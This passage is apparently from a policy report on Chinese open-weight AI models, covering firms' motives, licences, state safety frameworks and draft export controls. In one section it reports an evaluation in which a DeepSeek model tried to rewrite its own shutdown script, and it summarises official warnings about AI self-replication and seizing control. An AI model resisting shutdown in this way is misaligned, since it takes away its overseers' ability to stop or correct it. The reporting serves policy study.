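Yang's views have shifted. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were closed, he said that closed models would end up better because they attract more talent and money. He said that if he had a leading model, publishing it would very likely be irrational, though "the laggards" might publish theirs. By August 2025 Moonshot had opened Kimi K2, and Yang called the decision a mixture of belief and market tactics. For example, he said, a start-up building a legal assistant can train a specialised version of K2 with its own tools, becoming a user that Moonshot would not have found by itself.

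Li Zixuan makes a similar case for Zhipu: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." He argues that open release can make a company famous, and that some of the people who hear about it will pay for its API or work with it in other ways.

He also said that Zhipu has to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". A customer that runs the model on its own servers doesn't have to send its prompts and documents to a company in China. Of the commercial benefits of openness, this is probably the hardest to get another way, because a Chinese company could become well known through advertising but can't easily persuade a foreign bank to send it confidential data.

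Liang has emphasized money less. In a 2024 interview, he said the advantages of staying closed are temporary, since even OpenAI couldn't prevent others from catching up. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said contributing to it earns respect. Meinhardt and colleagues also mention credibility among fellow researchers as a motive.

Alibaba can also profit from its cloud business, the largest in China. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says open models drive demand for computing, which the company sells. According to the newsletter AI Central, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud services for their finished products. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, though it's unclear how much of that came from users of open models. Tsai has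 also said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source.

### Borrowing other people's computers

Moonshot has no such cloud business. Within days of launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Once a company publishes its weights, other companies can serve the users it has to turn away. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says release lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Soon after Moonshot published K3, OpenRouter was offering it from seven providers (Willison, 2026).

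Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of chips explains much about why Chinese firms release their weights. If it did, they argue, firms with few chips would publish their weights and firms with many would keep theirs closed. Instead, Alibaba, which has the most chips in China, has published the most models, while smaller start-ups often tried to charge for access first. They add that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity, and that Meta published Llama without facing export controls.

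Alibaba is weaker evidence against the shortage theory than it looks. It published many models, but between January 2025 and the summer of 2026 it kept the largest ones, the Max line, for its own cloud. The theory predicts this, since Alibaba has the most computers. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity even though there was spare capacity elsewhere in China. Chan thinks limited compute makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it, which fits both companies better than saying that compute is the whole explanation or no part of it.

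### Chinese chips and a supply that nobody can cut off

Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching to a rival costly. When a company publishes a model's weights, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to that model without negotiating access. Liang told investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage, although production was still a bottleneck and it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

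On 2 December 2026 DeepSeek also published much of the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cui (崔, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* that this code already serves large numbers of V4.1 Flash users. With prompts averaging 98,400 tokens, the system typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, told Cui that DeepSeek had not published every component of the full service. He expects that as more everyday use moves to Chinese chips, companies can save their best foreign chips for training the next generation of models. Publishing this code therefore also eases the chip shortage for training, though indirectly.

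Some Chinese companies now also train models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan trained and ran a trillion-parameter model on them in June, according to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), a longer Chinese version of the People's Daily article.

The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang cite, say that anyone who depends on a foreign closed model sends data abroad, cannot oversee the system, and can lose access whenever the owner decides. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still switch it off. Only a user who holds the weights can keep a model running offline. Holding the weights also lets banks, ministries and the armed forces train the model on secret data. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an owner did cut off access in 2026, when Anthropic stopped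 offering Fable 5 internationally. Z.ai released a large open model the following day.

Open weights protect foreign users from dependence on China in the same way. A company in Singapore that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it if relations with Beijing worsen, so published weights give the Chinese government less leverage than an API would. Users who depend on updates and support would still face some pressure. Zhang expects a softer influence, in which countries that adopt the models also accept Chinese technical standards. Official documents support open source for several of these reasons, but the argument about dependence better explains why a government would welcome open weights than why a start-up would pay to produce them.

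### What outsiders can inspect

DeepSeek also makes a safety argument for openness. Its risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, says that open distribution speeds up research and lets outsiders inspect how models behave, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy also sets conditions for releasing the company's most capable weights. Yang says that Chinese open models have become important research samples for institutions abroad. DeepSeek and Yang's company both gain commercially from releasing weights, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

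Researchers who hold the weights can test a model without the provider's filters, examine its internal activity, and repeat a test on exactly the same version, whereas a developer can change a hosted model between tests. In an evaluation that Concordia AI published in late November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of runs with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them.

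So inspecting the weights can reveal loss-of-control risks, since resisting shutdown is the sort of behaviour the scientists worry about. But the discovery helps mainly with the next model, because copies already downloaded keep the flaw and lack the filters that had partly suppressed it. If the developer gave independent testers private access to the weights before release, they could learn the same things while there was still time to fix or withhold the model.

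People who inspect published weights also cannot see what a company is building but has not released, and the Singapore Consensus predicts that the danger of losing control will arise in those unreleased systems. Companies usually keep their training data private too, and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that this should make organisations cautious about adopting open-weight models.

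A senior engineer at Zhipu offered Cheung and Wang a different reassurance. He said that few people have enough computers to run the largest models on a scale that could threaten China's national security, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable, but it addresses only attacks on China by people, not what a model might do by itself. It also weakens as smaller models improve. Alibaba says its Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, can run on a laptop in compressed form.

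### The firms that hold back

ByteDance releases the weights of some models but keeps Doubao and its leading image and video generators closed. It already reaches huge numbers of people through its own apps, so it presumably has less to gain than a start-up does from the publicity and outside hosting that open weights can bring.

Alibaba has wavered on how much to release. It sold access to its Max models and published the weights of smaller ones, such as Qwen3.6-27B. In January 2026 Chinese media reported that the company's technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud unit's chief technology officer. In April Alibaba said it would keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable for paying customers, and it then kept Qwen3.7-Max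 closed.

On 19 July, however, Alibaba announced that Qwen3.8, including the flagship, would be open-weight. According to The Strategist, it was probably responding to Xi Jinping, who had endorsed "open source and openness" two days earlier. Competition would explain the timing equally well, since Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its best ones closed. No public evidence shows which pressure mattered more.

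Even then, Alibaba kept some features for its hosted model. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the hosted Qwen3.8-Max is based on the published weights but has more features, including the ability to read images and to answer without a long reasoning step.

Moonshot has had a milder version of the same argument. Technical staff told The Strategist's contributor in May that the researchers favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Tang Jie, whose company competes with Moonshot, had already argued for having both in a 2025 article for People's Daily. He called open and closed models the "two legs" of the industry, which together would help the ecosystem develop and safeguard national security.

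### Charging the hosts

Outside hosts solve Moonshot's shortage of computers, but they also compete with it for customers. Under a licence like MIT, a large cloud company can download a model, sell access to it and pay the developer nothing. In 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba began to change this for their largest models.

| Model | Main terms |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open models | Mostly the MIT licence, with no payment for hosting |
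| Kimi K3 | A host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | A host, or the seller of an "AI work assistant", needs a separate licence above $50 million over 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use |

The full Kimi licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, applies the revenue test to hosts, meaning companies that let others use the model or train it further with real control over the inputs. A company that builds the model into a specific product doesn't count as a host, but a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt from both rules, however large the company, and so is use through Moonshot's certified partners.

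The licence doesn't set a price, but the newsletter Interconnected predicts that Moonshot will use the separate agreements to collect part of the hosts' revenue. Alibaba's plan is more explicit. Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights* reports that the company wants large cloud providers to share what they earn from hosting the model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* gives the $50 million threshold. These terms partly reverse the trend towards looser licences that Meinhardt and colleagues saw in 2025, though only for the biggest models and hosts.

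The agreements also give a developer a list of the largest companies that run its model and a contract with each of them, neither of which it had under the MIT licence. The developer could use those contracts to require filters, identity checks or prompt updates. The public Kimi K3 licence contains none of these terms and only requires users to obey the law. Such contracts also would not cover a private user who runs the model for internal purposes, or anyone who ignores the licence.

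## How Chinese state documents pair openness with control

Kimi K3's licence requires users to obey the law, but very little Chinese law deals with published weights. Readers have to piece together the government's position from plans, diplomatic proposals, technical guidance and speeches, most of which are not binding. In most of them, officials encourage open source and also insist that AI stay controllable. Xi (2026) did both within two paragraphs in his 17 July speech to the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*.

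The table lists the main texts in order. TC260, which issued two of them, is a committee under the Cyberspace Administration and drafts many of China's technical AI standards.

| Document | On open source | On control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | "Open source and openness" is a basic principle | AI should develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way | National policy |
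| Interim measures on generative AI services, August 2023 | No provision on open models | Rules on content, data and users; nothing on AI escaping human control | Binding |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Encouragement to share knowledge and open-source technology | AI always under human control | Diplomatic proposal |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Support for open-source terms; a warning about flaws passed to other models | A warning about self-replication and AI seizing control | Guidance |
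| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Cross-border open-source communities, with safety rules for them | Risk testing, tiered management, emergency response | Diplomatic proposal |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Support for open-source projects and rewards for contributors | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | National policy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Warnings about inherited flaws and "malicious models" | Final authority for humans; circuit breakers | Guidance |
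| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "Encourage open source" | AI always under human control; better measures against loss of control | Statement of policy |

Official support for open source has become more practical since 2017, when it was a principle. In its August 2025 AI Plus opinions on spreading AI through the economy, the State Council wanted universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and academics' records. Diplomats had also begun to use open source. Sheehan describes the 2023 initiative as the start of a pitch to developing countries that presents China as the open partner. In the initiative, Xi criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI".

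The strongest language on openness and on control tends to come from different offices. The State Council was most enthusiastic about open source in its AI Plus opinions, where the model risks it named were black-box reasoning, hallucination and algorithmic discrimination. TC260 has used the strongest language on loss of control, but it writes standards and has no say over industrial policy.

### Equal weight to development and security

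Chinese state documents join the two aims with the phrase *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), meaning equal weight to development and security. Webster connects it with Xi's 2014 declaration that development is the foundation of security and security is the precondition of development. The 2023 generative AI measures, which are binding, include the phrase as a principle of state policy.

Xi used it again in July 2026, but it appears only in the Chinese version. The official English version drops the balance and keeps only the promise about safety, stating that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

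Officials can't tell from the phrase what to do when the two aims conflict. Three consecutive principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) show the difficulty: China should put equal emphasis on development and security, "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and treat the prevention of risks as "the starting point and ultimate goal". An official could cite these principles either to approve a risky release or to block it.

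The ambiguity does little harm for many policies, since a government can fund both AI research and cyber defence in the same budget. It is harder to manage with open weights, because officials can delay a release or ask for changes to the model, but the weights are ultimately either public or not. The formula includes no threshold of danger, no way to measure danger, and no indication of who decides.

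Open weights can both help and harm security as Beijing understands it, because that idea, Cheung and Wang explain, includes sovereignty and development. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that open weights cannot be recalled, but also called them "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

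According to a summary by the research firm China Policy, Gou Husheng, who heads a state consulting firm, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in September 2025 that China should neither slam on the brakes from fear nor floor the accelerator for the sake of innovation. His advice rules out both extremes but doesn't say where between them policy should fall. Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Beijing was giving development more weight than risk in both practice and rhetoric.

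### What the safety frameworks propose

In its 2024 framework, TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It listed this loss of control last among "ethical risks", after discrimination and disturbance of the traditional social order.

The remedies were much weaker than the warning. TC260 proposed two technical measures against ethical risks: filtering data and outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields. Neither would do much about a model that was copying itself between rented servers. A more relevant general measure elsewhere in the framework called for registering systems above an unspecified level of computing and reasoning capacity, and protecting them from design through to maintenance. The scientists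 at Oxford had asked for similar registration a year earlier.

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025, with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the new version added a governance principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer describe an appendix of principles whose top item is a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The drafters also suggested circuit breakers and one-click control to stop a system at once in "extreme situations".

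Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary for the Cyberspace Administration's website. According to China Daily, Wang thought the core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. He listed humanity's long-term survival, national security and social stability among the things to protect.

Circuit breakers can still work with open-weight models because they are built into the system that runs the model. A power company that runs Qwen on its own machines can install one without asking Alibaba, but it has to choose to do so.

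Flaws inherited from open models get less attention. TC260 noted in 2024 that a security flaw in a foundation model (a general-purpose model) passes to the models that developers build from it. The closest it came to a remedy was asking companies that offer AI services to review the original developers' statements of responsibility, to help trace failures back through the chain of developers.

By 2025 the drafters were more worried. They warned that open models could spread and amplify defects, and would make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, but find the proposed countermeasure unsatisfying. It is one sentence saying that assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models "should be strengthened". It doesn't specify who should do the assessment or what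 should happen if the result is bad, so a developer could publish a model with a known defect and still be following the advice.

One protection in the frameworks still applies after a model's weights are released. In both versions, TC260 told developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. Other measures depend on the provider being able to monitor its customers. In 2024, for example, TC260 wanted better ways to trace the end use of AI systems, to keep them out of weapons programmes. In the same framework, it recommended releasing AI technology to the public as open source to secure the supply chain. The drafters didn't explain how anyone would trace a model released that way.

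The grading scheme in version 2.0 has a similar gap. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, where people use it and on what scale. A developer about to publish weights can measure the system's intelligence but can only guess where and how widely people will use it.

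### From guidance to standards

Neither framework is binding. The Cyberspace Administration calls version 2.0 a technical document in the official announcement, which Geopolitechs translates in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Geopolitechs thinks the agency has used TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence while avoiding new binding laws.

This kind of guidance can still turn into something firmer. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng based on Concordia AI's research, describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards, and ideas can move between them quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. By autumn 2025, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the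 framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

Labelling is a much easier subject than loss of control, though, and officials may not be in a hurry to address loss of control. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking may already be out of date. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks in September 2026, the same month that TC260 issued version 3.0 of its framework.

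### Which acts the binding rules reach

The 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. In practice, this covers general chatbots. According to China Policy, providers had filed 748 generative AI services and registered another 435 applications by the end of 2025, well over half of each in that year.

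| Act | Duty under the 2023 measures |
|---|---|
| Training a model and keeping it private | None |
| Publishing the weights | None |
| Running a chatbot for the public in China | Security assessment and filing |
| Offering the public in China an app built on somebody else's model | The app's provider files or registers it, and displays the model's name and filing number |
| Running downloaded weights inside a company | None |
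| Serving only users abroad | None |

Publishing weights does not by itself trigger a duty to assess or file anything, because uploading a file is not offering a service as the measures define it. A developer who put a working demonstration beside the download link would probably be offering a service, but the duty would apply to the demonstration, not the weights.

Regulators still have some indirect influence over what companies publish. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also serve the Chinese public, so the measures' rules on training data apply to them as providers. If a company publishes the same model it serves, users elsewhere get weights that it trained with Chinese regulators in mind. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release.

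However, the assessment isn't designed to find the dangers that worry the scientists. Sheehan and Singer say the core purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns. In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says China concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on foundation models. Under these measures, a company could publish a model that can copy itself even if no one in government had tested it for that ability.

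The Cyberspace Administration has also extended its recurring *Qinglang* ("clear and bright") campaigns, originally a clean-up of online content, to open-source communities. China Policy reports that authorities can penalise a website that hosts models if it fails to verify its users' identities, has no emergency procedures, or is slow to remove a problematic model or dataset. This gives them real power over distribution in China but only weak power abroad, since ModelScope, the main Chinese site for sharing models, holds around 170,000 of them and the US-based Hugging Face holds over 2 million.

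More rules for hosts may follow. A consortium that includes Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has drafted a voluntary technical standard for platforms that share open models. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, wants regulators to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users instead of copying the rules for closed models. This would suit a company that publishes weights, because much of the burden would fall on others. It would also give responsibility to those who can act on a copy once it is running.

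Export control is a different branch of law. In 2024, TC260 reminded developers that they must follow export rules when they provide models abroad. The Ministry of Commerce's October 2026 draft deals with advanced models far more directly.

### Two readings of Xi's speech

In July 2026, then, no binding rule on AI services stopped a Chinese developer from releasing a model's weights. People who follow AI policy listened to Xi for a sign that this would change, and many heard a sign that it would not. Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had framed China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Xi only asked countries to encourage open source, but Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, went further at the same conference. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) records his promise that China would provide open-source,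 high-performance large models to the world.

Some analysts who think the state endorses open source also expect it to impose conditions. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) concludes that China is not about to abandon open source but ranks stability ahead of near-term gains. In the DigiChina forum, Trivium's Kendra Schaefer predicts more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

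Webster reads the speech as a qualified endorsement of openness. Xi called for openness under the first of four "observations" and for secure and controllable AI under the second. Webster sees this as the old pairing of development and security, with the tension between them unresolved. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more pessimistic and predicts that the two aims will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve.

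Xi gave open source one line in the speech, much like the one in the 2023 initiative. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed, because open models are its best selling point abroad and much of the speech was addressed to developing countries. Xi then opened his conclusion with an old saying about the wise adapting to changing circumstances. Sheehan suspects Xi meant that the current plan would hold only as long as the technology allowed, though Sheehan acknowledges he may be over-reading the saying.

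Some Chinese commentators treat openness and security as compatible. In a *Beijing Review* article, Jiang Tianjiao (2026) of Fudan University recommends open source code, wider sharing of technology, and equal weight for development and security. This view is probably closest to how officials would like the world to hear the speech, but it doesn't help anyone decide about a particular model.

Readers also disagree about the closing line on loss of control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that considers advanced AI an existential danger, presents it as a warning that AI could escape human control. Rebecca Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, says it is Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, although he used the term at a Politburo study session in January when discussing future technologies in general.

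Sheehan agrees that the line is striking and expects it to help people who work on preventing loss of control. But his caution that control means more than stopping rogue AI applies here too, and the state's own texts support it. In the 2024 framework, TC260 used "loss of control" for self-driving cars and medical systems that fail after misuse or attack, and wrote elsewhere of AI trying to seize control from humans. In version 2.0, the drafters also warned of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that dangerous information reaches the wrong people. Arcesati discusses an essay, published in *Qiushi* just before the speech, that uses human control even more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement and power in an age of AI.

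These meanings lead to different policies on weights. If Xi mainly had failing machines in mind, the remedy is better engineering in factories and cars, and his remark has little to do with open release. If he was worried about weapons knowledge, that would justify filtering training data or withholding some models. If he feared rogue AI, developers would also need to test models that never leave the laboratory.

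Events since July fit Webster's reading better than an unconditional endorsement. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, and no official stopped it. But before Xi spoke, the Ministry of Commerce had talked with developers about limiting foreign access, and its export-control draft followed in October. Neither step is a retreat from open source in general, so both are also consistent with Schaefer's conditional version.

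Webster expects officials to restrict releases only when a danger they can't otherwise reduce outweighs the economic and reputational gains. He doubts that political dissent will be the trigger, because people in China have to pass identity checks to reach a large audience online, whatever model they use. He thinks a more likely trigger is a serious cyberattack carried out with a Chinese model, or a demonstration that one could help someone make a pathogen. Even then, he says, Beijing might still allow releases but require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

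## Export rules that sort models into tiers

Officials who want both open models and control over them can let developers publish ordinary models, review the strongest and keep the most sensitive in China. Chinese lawyers call this tiered governance (*fenji guanli*, 分级管理). Legal scholars had argued for it for some years before the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) put a version of it into a draft export control list in October 2026.

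### What the scholars proposed

According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University set out three tiers of technology at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. "Strategic and frontier" technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would release it only within a strictly controlled scope.

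Chen sorts technology by its importance to the country but sets no thresholds for the tiers, so someone would still have to decide where a given model belongs. Huang Li, whose research has support from a major National Social Science Fund project, focuses instead on what a stranger could do with a model's weights. Huang wants a negative list of models that nobody may publish, covering any whose weights could help someone synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

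Huang's list is closer to the scientists' red line on weapons, but that line forbids only a *substantial* increase in anyone's ability to design them. Without a similar qualifier, Huang's criterion on vulnerabilities would cover nearly every strong coding model, because finding flaws in software is part of ordinary programming. Neither Chen nor Huang includes a category for models that might escape human control.

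Several other legal scholars favour tiers, including Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to ordinary readers. None of this had legal force, but the ministry was already discussing limits with the companies.

### The ministry's talks with developers

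The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, describes a month of meetings led by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission took part. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and neither the ministry nor the companies responded to questions.

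Two of those people said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open. The talks also covered models the companies had not yet released, and any limits might apply only to future models. One person said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

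Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity professionals, could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, and the company switched both off worldwide because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Beijing was also trying to keep its AI industry at home. In April the state planner had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

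These are fears about a rival's weapon and about losing valuable technology. Reuters' sources did not mention any fear that Chinese models would escape human control.

By 22 July the ministry was also asking AI and chip companies about training data and chip designs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from Beijing Dacheng Law Offices, took part in the consultations. They later told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministry had changed some of the AI items after its first draft and had taken account of many of the companies' concerns in the published version, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

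### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, and invited comments until 15 November (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The notice, Announcement No. 48, also required exporters to register before exporting any of the 40, from the day of the announcement. Fortune covered it in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), but "implements" is accurate only for the registration requirement, since the list was still a proposal.

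The catalogue has existed since 2001. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated the July 2025 version, it divides technologies into prohibited ones, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which require permission under procedures set by other laws. Of the 40 proposed additions, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

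The table lists the main AI items. The details come from the spokesperson's answers to reporters, printed in full in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026); a reading of the draft's Annex 1 in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026); and Yuyuan Tantian's explanation.

| Technology | Proposed status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited | Depends on the data |
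| Agents mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Agents that reach a high level of performance |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | Systems that write harmful software and keep altering it |
| The largest or strongest models | Restricted | 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank |
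| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Any size |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | Thresholds of 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted | Finding security flaws in software |
| AI chip design | Restricted | Chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards |

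China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. "Important data" is the next class down, and a model trained on it would need a licence even if it were small enough to run on a phone.

### Three ways for a model to become restricted

The restriction would cover the weights, source code and other core parts of any model that meets at least one of the three tests in the table's fourth row, according to Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026). The draft names no models.

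Size is the easiest test to apply. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold. The test appears to count all of a model's parameters, including those that are inactive on a given query.

The computing test is harder for such designs to reach. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter in use and every token of text:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

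A very large model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 170 trillion tokens. Chinese developers have usually reported training on tens of trillions, so such a model could be well over the size limit but well under the computing limit. Officials would also need the developer's records to check the computing figure, whereas anyone with the weights can count the parameters.

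A model meets the test of rank if it has reached a "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The same files could be restricted in March and unrestricted in June because rivals had released better models. That makes more sense for protecting a technological lead than for containing danger, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so after it falls to eleventh place.

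A model also has no public rank until people outside the company have used it. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service before it uploaded the weights, so outside rankings existed by the time of the export. A developer that published the weights on the first day would have to guess its model's rank.

Bloomberg also reports that the evaluations cover safety as well as performance, so under a literal reading of the rules, a model could be restricted for ranking among the ten safest in the world. The ministries presumably did not intend this, and companies could have raised it during the comment period.

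Small models mostly fall below the thresholds of all three tests. Qwen3.8-27B has about one seventy-fifth of the parameters needed. A model of that size trained to be exceptionally good at one dangerous task could still rank far from the top on general evaluations. The ministries could regulate it only under another item on the list, such as the ones on malicious code or vulnerabilities.

### What can still leave China

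The draft exempts technology that is already public, but not a model that a company has yet to release. Some early coverage, including the summary of Stan's article, was therefore only partly right to say that the draft exempts open source.

The controls in the notice do not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. This excludes the weights of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which are already on the internet. The ministries had little choice, since requiring a licence for files that anyone can download would achieve nothing.

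For a new open release, the spokesperson promised "automatic licences and other facilitation measures", so that exporters could in essence "file and export at once" (*ji bao ji chu*, 即报即出). The ministry grants an automatic licence on filing, without reviewing the case. It offers the same treatment to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research with foreign resources or help set international standards. The ministry also promised extra support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that 29 countries founded in July.

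Companies don't need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model. The spokesperson said this covers APIs, apps, web pages, software subscriptions and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. The rule depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer in Brazil sends a prompt to a server in Hangzhou, the weights stay in China. Lightweight local versions fit this reasoning less well because some of the weights end up abroad, but these versions are presumably less capable than the full model.

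In June, the American government restricted a hosted service, which is nearly the opposite of the Chinese draft's approach. Its January 2025 framework on AI diffusion was closer to the draft. That framework, which the government withdrew before it took effect, would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models and exempted published weights.

The ministries' middle tier is much less strict than the one Chen proposed. Chen wanted frontier open-source technology to go through substantive export controls and a security assessment. The ministries would classify a frontier model as restricted but let its developer publish it after filing a form. They also define the top tier by training data for models and by intended customer for agents, whereas Chen defined it by national security in general.

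### Who has registered

The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, and whenever else MOFCOM tells them to. A sale like that of Manus to Meta would count as coming under foreign ownership or control. Publishing weights under a licence that lets people anywhere use them seems to count as licensing for use abroad.

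Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. It suits the sale of a factory process much better than an upload to Hugging Face, which has no particular recipient or price. The information listed in the notice doesn't include safety test results.

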